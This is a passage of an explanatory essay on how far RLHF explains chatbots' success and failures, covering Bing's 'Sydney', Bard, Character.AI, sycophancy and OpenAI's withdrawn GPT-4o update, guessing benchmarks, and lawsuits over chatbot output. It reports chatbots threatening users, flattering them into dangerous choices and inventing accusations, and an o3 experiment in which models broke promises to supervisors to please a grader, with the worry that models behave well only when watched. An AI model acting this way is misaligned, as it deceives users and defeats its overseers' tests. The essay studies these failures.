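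Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise said in March 2023 that ChatGPT's usability mattered, rather than the underlying model. By usability he meant "both the RLHF and the interface to it", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*.

Leike's remark is more believable because a company has little commercial reason to play down how new its model is. The stronger base model can't explain the timing by itself, because developers had been able to use it for months. But none of the three tried to say how much of the success was due to the training and how much to the interface. By most accounts, OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to take off, so its staff were explaining the success in hindsight.

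Journalists have often been less careful to separate RLHF from supervised fine-tuning. An article on the website of UNMC, a medical center in Nebraska, credits RLHF, "more than any other advance", with making chatbots mainstream. It describes workers who showed ChatGPT how to respond to particular questions, rated its responses and corrected its mistakes. The demonstrations, and perhaps the corrections, are used for supervised fine-tuning, so the article credits RLHF with the results of both methods.

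### Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. The chatbot could look up current web pages, and Microsoft said its model was more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT, according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Microsoft confirmed in March that the model was an early version of GPT-4.

Within days, early users were posting alarming conversations. The chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, discovered that a user, Marvin von Hagen, had published its confidential rules. It told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Zvi's *AI #1* describes this exchange as arguably the one that started it all. Sydney also told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In another conversation, quoted in Freethink's *How “InstructGPT” lobotomizes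 the insanity of raw GPT*, it made up a story about spying on people through their webcams.

Most users probably never saw anything like this. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, says Bing could become repetitive, or reply in the wrong tone, in sessions of 15 or more questions. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, wrote on Twitter that most conversations lasted one to three turns. He explained that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what. If someone was arguing, it continued the argument, and sometimes it predicted the user's next message instead of replying. The original BlenderBot had also confused speakers, and Bing still did so with a far more capable model.

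Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, with at most 50 a day. If each reply had a 0.5 percent chance of being unacceptable, this would cut the share of conversations with at least one such reply from about 9.5 percent at 20 turns to

$$1 - 0.995^{5} \approx 2.5\%.$$

The real benefit was probably larger, because Bing's failures came mostly late in long conversations. Users disliked the limit, and 94 percent of the 64 people who answered a poll by Parakhin wanted more than the slightly looser limit he was offering. But Microsoft could impose the original limit at once, without retraining anything.

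### Was Sydney a chatbot without RLHF?

Habryka thought Bing settled the argument. If Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and got Sydney, he argued, then the choice of method made the difference between a viable product and an "economically unviable" one. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Bing.

His argument depended on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had received an unfinished GPT-4 with little or no RLHF, and had quickly fine-tuned it on sample conversations to release it before Google's chatbot. Bing's repetitiveness was typical of base models. In Microsoft's account of its safety work, Sarah Bird, who led the engineering team for responsible AI, described fine-tuning, simulated hostile users and automatic classification of bad conversations, but did not mention a reward model.

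Later reporting supports part of this theory. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a version of GPT-4 without more training, because it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. That is fairly good evidence that the training was incomplete, but "more training" could mean several things.

Other statements suggest the opposite, or at least make the timing uncertain. A New Yorker article from late 2023, based largely on interviews at Microsoft, described the company using RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers questioning the model and choosing between pairs of answers. The article did not make clear whether this happened before or after Sydney's debut. On March 1, 2023, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new choice of conversation styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" and different prompts, so Microsoft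 was apparently using RLHF within a month of the launch. In an undated article, Microsoft credits RLHF with "step-function improvements" in the quality of generative AI, but it is discussing the method in general. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have said plainly whether the February version had RLHF.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, listed other possibilities in Communications of the ACM at the time. Four came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton:

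- Microsoft released a new model without safeguards.
- It found its filter too annoying to use in a search engine.
- It switched the filter off during the limited release to learn what could go wrong.
- It expected a well-written prompt to be enough.

Marcus added that Microsoft might have applied OpenAI's existing RLHF training to a newer model and found that it no longer worked. If so, Sydney would be evidence that RLHF is fragile, nearly the opposite of Habryka's conclusion.

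In April 2026, Parakhin told the technology podcast Latent Space that Sydney's personality was deliberate and that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping it. He said he had learned from working on Alice, a digital assistant at the Russian company Yandex, that an assistant should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that draws people in.

He also said that Microsoft had first released Sydney in India, on a model built by Microsoft and Nvidia instead of OpenAI. Some users there thought people were writing the replies as a prank, and some complained that the chatbot was gaslighting them. If Sydney was already behaving this way on a different base model, Microsoft's own choices probably explain more of its character than the lack of RLHF on GPT-4 does. A company that wanted an edgy chatbot could even have used RLHF to produce one.

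Parakhin was speaking more than three years later and may remember the design as more deliberate than it was. He also did not say that anyone intended the threats. Still, a comparison between ChatGPT and Bing now has to allow for a different base model, live web search, a deliberately provocative personality and a rushed schedule, as well as any difference in RLHF. Web search may have been especially important, because the chatbot could find Sydney's strangest replies after users posted them online and take them into its context.

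Microsoft also had warnings before the launch. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, said of Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Fortune (2023) found that, months earlier, a version of the chatbot in India had called a user "either delusional or paranoid" when he mentioned sharing screenshots. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, reportedly against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from their joint safety board. Public testing had therefore revealed the problem, as Scott thought it would, but Microsoft missed it or did not act on it.

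"Economically unviable" was too strong. Microsoft never withdrew the Bing chatbot, although it had withdrawn Tay, and 71 percent of searchers gave the new Bing a thumbs up in its first week, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft*. That is Microsoft's own figure, and early testers tend to be enthusiasts, but it suggests that Sydney's worst conversations did not spoil the product for most people. Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF seems to have come true, but Microsoft also introduced new prompts and limited conversation length, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to RLHF.

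### Character.AI

Microsoft wrote in its blog post that some people were using Bing for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully envisioned. Character.AI already offered a service designed for this. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA, founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google. They opened the service to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Users talk to characters such as historical figures, cartoon heroes and imaginary friends, and can create their own by writing a description and some sample dialogue. The service displays a notice that everything the characters say is made up.

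In March 2023, investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion, and that May it began selling subscriptions for $9.99 a month. Its popularity could be strong evidence in the dispute about RLHF if we knew how the company had trained its models. Someone in the discussion of Christiano's essay raised it as a possible example of a successful chatbot that relied on prompts and fine-tuning on role-play, but conceded that the company might have used RLHF to keep the characters consistent. Nobody in the discussion knew whether it had.

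Character.AI is better evidence about how much predictability customers want. A villain who insults the user is playing the part well, and customers don't mind that a pirate's life story is invented. Fewer kinds of reply are unacceptable than in a search engine, so the same model can fail far less often. AI Dungeon had already shown this with GPT-3. Parakhin's remark about edginess suggests that some unpredictability may even have been a selling point.

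But some replies are unacceptable even from a fictional character, particularly when the user is a child or in distress. Families later sued Character.AI over harm to children, so the full consequences of its failures were not clear at launch.

Google had kept its chatbots private. Two engineers who had built chatbots there founded Character.AI and released one to the public within about a year of leaving. The comparison is imperfect because they built a new system, but it suggests that Google was cautious partly because of its position as a company, and not only because the technology wasn't ready.

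### Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft's event and two months after Google executives had cited reputational risk as a reason for caution. It opened Bard to the public in March. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that Bard would at first use a smaller version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and so could serve more people.

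The harm that Google had feared came almost immediately. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. After Reuters reported the error on February 8, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's announcement, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the error. Google still released Bard six weeks later.

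Competition explains this more simply than better training does, because ChatGPT greatly increased what Google stood to lose by waiting. Google may well have improved LaMDA over the winter, but its executives had worried about made-up facts, and the advertisement showed that Bard still produced them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said openly that he wanted to force Google to act. "I want people to know that we made them dance", he told The Verge, in an interview that Neuron Makers' *Code Red* quotes.

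Microsoft had also become bolder. It had held back DialoGPT's decoder in 2019, but it released Bing despite OpenAI's warnings. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. The AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concludes that ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release their chatbots. It quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, who calls the competition "a race to the bottom".

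ChatGPT may also have changed Google's estimate of how much damage a chatbot's failures would do. By February 2023, tens of millions of people had used a chatbot that made things up, and they kept using it. Google could see that the public would forgive more than its executives had assumed, at least from a product that came with warnings. If RLHF made ChatGPT well-behaved enough to stay available through its first months, it helped start the competition that led Google to risk releasing Bard. But if Christiano is right that a ChatGPT trained with supervised learning alone would have been about as popular, the same competition would have followed without RLHF.

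## Failures of chatbots trained on human feedback

Training on human feedback did not fix some old failures, such as made-up facts, and seems to have made others worse. It rewards replies that people approve of, so it also rewards flaws that people like or fail to notice. It is hard to tell which failures it caused, because base models have most of them to some degree.

### Sycophancy

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first systematic findings on sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They found that RLHF made models more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did this more.

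A year later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found all of them sycophantic. They rated a piece of writing more favorably if the user claimed to have written it, leaned toward answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes. They also dropped correct answers when the user merely asked, "Are you sure?"

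The same researchers looked for the cause in the comparisons of replies that Anthropic used for training. Both the human judges and the reward models trained on their judgments preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a truthful one often enough to matter.

Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose that when two replies are equally good, labelers pick the one that agrees with the user 55 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices will give agreement a bonus of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$ points. By the formula for the best possible result of RLHF with a KL penalty, training then multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by

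$$e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, and a model that used to agree half the time will agree 88 percent of the time. The numbers are invented and real training falls short of the formula, but even a mild preference for flattery among labelers can produce a model that flatters users.

RLHF isn't the only source of sycophancy. DialoGPT and GPT-3, which were not trained with RLHF, agreed more readily with offensive comments than with safe ones. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic on questions of opinion. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues conclude that RLHF has not solved sycophancy and can amplify it, but that how much of it RLHF causes "remains unclear".

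Developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it. Wei and colleagues reduced it by fine-tuning models on a small set of examples that taught them to disagree with users' incorrect statements. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 percent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. At the time, OpenAI did not test new versions of ChatGPT's models for sycophancy before releasing them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon reported that the chatbot was praising trivial messages extravagantly and endorsing dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

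*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of the incident. By Sunday, April 27, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains each update with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been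 holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the signals, but a simple example with two signals illustrates the problem. Let the total reward be

$$R = w\,r_{\text{primary}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal but 2 points more on the thumbs signal. If $w$ is 0.8, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If $w$ is 0.6, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor it. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which behavior the model learns.

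Training on customers' button presses is close to RLHF, with customers in place of labelers, so human feedback very probably contributed to this failure. But the older reward signals had restrained the same behavior, and OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning for the version it restored. The choice of feedback and the weight given to it therefore seem to have mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning.

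OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over theirs, and later called this "the wrong call".

Sycophancy is particularly awkward for a company because, unlike insults, it can raise a chatbot's ratings and so look like success by the company's usual measures. A company that relies on those ratings may misjudge even its own interests. In a randomized study in 2024, María Victoria Carro found that sycophantic behavior reduced people's trust in an assistant.

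OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch. It also wrote, "We can't predict every issue." The consequences may have been grave for some users, and a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI cites sycophancy.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

Training after pretraining can teach a model to decline when it doesn't know an answer, but companies have had very uneven success with this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models for this ability with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

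Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. It is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

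In late October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it had relatively few left to guess on, and the 59 percent does not mean that most of its answers were false.

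Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered 12 percent incorrectly. Those 12 points are 57 percent of the 21 points it did not get right. The same arithmetic fills in the gaps for other models:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
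|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer but still has the highest net score. Argon rarely makes anything up but gives a correct answer less than half the time. Per hundred questions, Fable gives 31 more correct answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true in a hospital, but it probably isn't for trivia questions.

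A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a chatbot useful. LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the leading models, has a rate of only 8 percent.

The rate can also vary widely between versions of a model, and even between settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high reasoning effort but 4 percent at medium. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was higher again. The field as a whole has improved since November 2025, when *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) found that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

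These error rates would be too high for most ordinary use, but the questions are difficult, and version 1.1 of the test left out those that had become too easy for current models. The test also measures what a model can recall, while many chatbots can now look things up.

The differences between models suggest that a company can greatly reduce guessing if it accepts a chatbot that declines more questions. The test cannot measure how much of the remaining guessing RLHF causes. Labelers who prefer confident answers would encourage guessing, but so would the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

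### Training toward the grader

Test results are a good guide to a chatbot's later behavior only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Reinforcement learning may make this less likely. During training, a grader scores each reply, and a model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, an observer can't distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one.

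Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

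They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Changing the grader's supposed preference from honesty to task completion thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one.

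The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little during the run. This suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. However, the trend was weaker on some tests, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main ones.

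This run involved more than RLHF. OpenAI designed it to improve o3's capabilities and left out safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues suspect the main cause is rewarding outcomes, such as code that passes its tests. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about InstructGPT or the first ChatGPT. It is more relevant to recent chatbots, since companies now combine preference training with rewards that a program can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but the experiment would lead us to expect this kind of behavior.

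Such a model could pass a safety test because it predicts that the test will reward good behavior, then behave differently where it predicts no grading. A company could therefore measure a low failure rate before launch and still be wrong about the rate in use.

### Can punishing bad replies ever be enough?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could largely solve and those that would remain in any version of the method. Careless labeling is in the first group. Companies often encourage labelers to rush by paying them per example, but could pay them differently.

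The more fundamental problems come from the limits of human judgment. In one experiment cited in a survey by Casper and colleagues, people checking summaries written by a model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reply can also mislead the people judging it, and RLHF then rewards that reply. With a limited budget, a company has to choose between collecting many judgments and having people read long conversations, which tends to make RLHF less effective in long conversations. The survey recommends several independent safeguards, but it doesn't estimate how often each problem affects users.

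In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten about Redwood Research, a safety organization that had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and punish about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander wrote that another 6,000 might halve it again, but the rate might never reach zero.

If every 6,000 examples did halve the failure rate, reducing it from one in 100 to one in a million would take about 13 halvings, or 80,000 examples, which is affordable. Finding the examples is harder. At one failure in 100, somebody would have to read 600,000 ordinary replies to collect 6,000 bad ones, and at one in 100,000, 600 million. Testers who try to provoke failures will find them faster, and Alexander guessed that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to have the public do this work for free.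 Determined users can still get prohibited output from chatbots trained this way.

Alexander also warned that careless RLHF could make a chatbot cycle through failures. Punishing unhelpful answers would encourage false ones, punishing false answers would encourage offensive ones, and so on. Anthropic's overcautious early assistants are an example of one failure replacing another. Last, Alexander worried that a more capable model might behave well only while someone was watching, though he thought ChatGPT was not nearly capable enough for this in 2022. The o3 experiment makes the worry more concrete, but it measured how the model responded to beliefs that researchers had planted and did not catch it waiting for a chance to misbehave.

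A product can be useful without a failure rate of zero, and Alexander largely accepted this for the products of the time. He expected chatbots to reach something like the usual standard of computer security, where a few experts can break a system but everyone else uses it as intended. ChatGPT's enormous audience is good evidence that people will put up with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong.

This reply is convincing when each failure does little harm and affects one person. It is much weaker when a single failure could be disastrous, and Alexander thought the whole approach would fail in that case. It also works poorly when many failures happen at once. Within two days, the GPT-4o update changed the behavior of a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, so an average failure rate measured the week before would have done little to help OpenAI plan for it.

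### Fewer failures, but harder ones to notice

RLHF is best at removing failures that labelers notice, so a larger share of the failures that remain are ones they tend to miss. Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's replies are insulting and another 5 percent contain a subtle falsehood. If training eliminates 95 percent of the insults but only 40 percent of the falsehoods, the total failure rate falls from 10 percent to 3.25 percent, while the share of failures that are falsehoods rises from 50 percent to 92 percent.

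These numbers are also invented, but the evidence fits the pattern fairly well. GPT-4 wrote far less toxic text than GPT-3.5, though RLHF may not be the main reason. The failures that persist tend to look like good replies. A made-up date looks like a real one, and a user may mistake flattery for good judgment. People could see at a glance that GPT-3's list of story prompts was a failure, but they may need to already know the right answer to spot a false one from a current model.

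Chatbots have become more predictable for the failures that someone measures. Google can state roughly how often Gemini 4 Carbon will guess on a fixed set of questions, which it couldn't do for Meena's offensive replies in 2020. But it can't predict which of a customer's questions will lead to a guess, and a company has no failure rate for problems it hasn't thought to test. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update but still had no test for it when deciding to launch.

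## What courts and regulators have made of chatbot output

People harmed by a chatbot's reply can sue the company that made the model, the company that runs the chatbot, or both. Lawyers have mostly used four kinds of claim, and a company's care in training its model matters much more in some than in others.

### Four kinds of claim

In a negligence claim, the person suing has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the harm. Safety training is useful evidence for the defense.

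Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful. The defect can be in the design, and courts often ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Defamation is a false statement about someone, made to a third person, that damages their reputation. The plaintiff also has to show fault, which for a private person usually means at least negligence. A public figure in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test is awkward to apply to a chatbot because nobody at the company reads the statement before the user does.

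Claims under consumer protection laws depend on what a company told the public about its chatbot, because those laws forbid deceptive selling. In the US, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can bring these claims on the public's behalf.

The stage of a case also matters. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit assumes for the moment that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and decides only that they could support a valid claim. A judge who grants summary judgment has looked at the evidence and found nothing for a jury to decide. A settlement ends the case without a ruling on who was right.

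### A refund from Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small case that reached a decision. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay.

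In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told the customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

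The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence for or against RLHF. It suggests that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, much as it is for its web pages, though the decision doesn't bind other courts. An airline can easily afford an occasional refund, so errors of this size are a poor reason to keep a chatbot off the market.

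### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a defense that Air Canada did not have. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the website.

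When a chatbot makes up the same accusation, there may be no customer to sue. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) asks, "When an AI model generates an output, whose speech is it?" A company can argue that its model only "remixes" what other people wrote in the training text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist anywhere until the chatbot wrote it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have come across. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

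The company has a better argument against liability when the user is mostly responsible for the output. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, told Reason magazine that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them.

In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the application of Section 230 to many generative AI features an issue of first impression, meaning that courts had yet to decide it. Some news reports, including Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), say that courts have already rejected Section 230 for chatbots. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* attributes such a ruling to the judge in a Florida case against Character.AI. But according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), that judge declined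 to resolve, at that early stage, defenses that depended on treating the companies as publishers. The firm adds that many chatbot cases rest on theories that don't involve Section 230.

The closest rulings concern advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, a federal court in California distinguished between publishing an advertiser's material and contributing to its content. Crowell & Moring report that the court set no fixed rule and treated the size of the contribution as a question of fact. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter warn that if other courts follow this ruling, platforms may lose their immunity for advertisements that their AI tools write. A chatbot usually contributes far more of the wording than an advertising tool does, so its maker would probably have a weaker claim to immunity.

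### Two false accusations

The most important ruling for RLHF so far is *Walters v. OpenAI*, because OpenAI used the method as part of its defense. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, he got an accurate summary. In a new conversation, he gave ChatGPT only a link. It first replied that it could not open links, but later in that conversation it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the real lawsuit, of embezzling its money.

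Riehl sat on the foundation's board and soon established that the accusation was made up. He and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat it, but according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), there is no evidence that it ever did. We would expect this from random sampling.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted summary judgment to OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Second, Walters had not shown fault. Third, Walters could not recover damages because he had admitted that he suffered no harm.

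RLHF came up under the second ground. OpenAI's expert said the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. The same expert said it was "nearly impossible to predict and prevent" every such error. Cason accepted both points, and Walters had offered no expert to dispute them.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. Cason answered that such a rule would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they were, and would in effect forbid them to run a language model. That reasoning is very helpful to the industry, but the law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak for us to learn much from it. A lawsuit by a plaintiff who lost a job over a false accusation, and who brings an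 expert witness, would be a much better test.

*Walters* settles little for other cases, as a Delaware suit against Google shows. Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. They included invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault, and Google did not contend that any were true. Google relied on *Walters*, but Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit on July 24, 2026. The judge explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) that Cason ruled in *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, while the Delaware court did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to which users.

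Starbuck also says he told Google about earlier falsehoods before suing. He says he posted about them publicly in 2023 and 2024, exchanged emails with an employee, and wrote to the company's legal department in the summer of 2025. OpenAI could say that nobody there knew about the sentence concerning Walters. Google will find that harder to say if its staff did nothing after learning that its chatbot kept producing claims that Starbuck had committed crimes.

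He also cites what he says are admissions by Google's AI that it showed falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 people and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. A chatbot can make up facts about itself as easily as about anyone else, so these admissions are very weak evidence unless Google's records support them. Adams let them stand because Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible at this stage. Adams did not find that Google defamed anybody, and Google's motion did not rely on Section 230.

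### Character.AI's settlement

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that one of the service's characters had encouraged him. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, including the claims of wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quotes her as writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) describes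 the free speech defense as rejected "at least for now". According to Quinn Emanuel, she also found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care, because the risks of such humanlike chatbots were foreseeable.

Character.AI and its business partner Google settled with Garcia in early 2026 and, according to Best Law Firms, also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. No court therefore decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death or whether its maker had been negligent. Companies often settle, including some that expect to win, so the settlements don't show that Character.AI and Google expected to lose.

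It is hard to say what better training would have changed. Most customers of a role-play service want a character to stay in role, but staying in role with a suicidal child can be disastrous. A labeler who saw only one reply at a time, and did not know who was reading it, might well have approved a reply that stayed in role.

### Private suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over his suicide. Their claims included wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In its November response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it and had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he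 had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

If the figure of 100 is right, it could help either side. It suggests that the safety training worked repeatedly. But it also means that the conversations continued even though ChatGPT had responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, and a jury might ask why OpenAI hadn't built it to do something else after so many signs.

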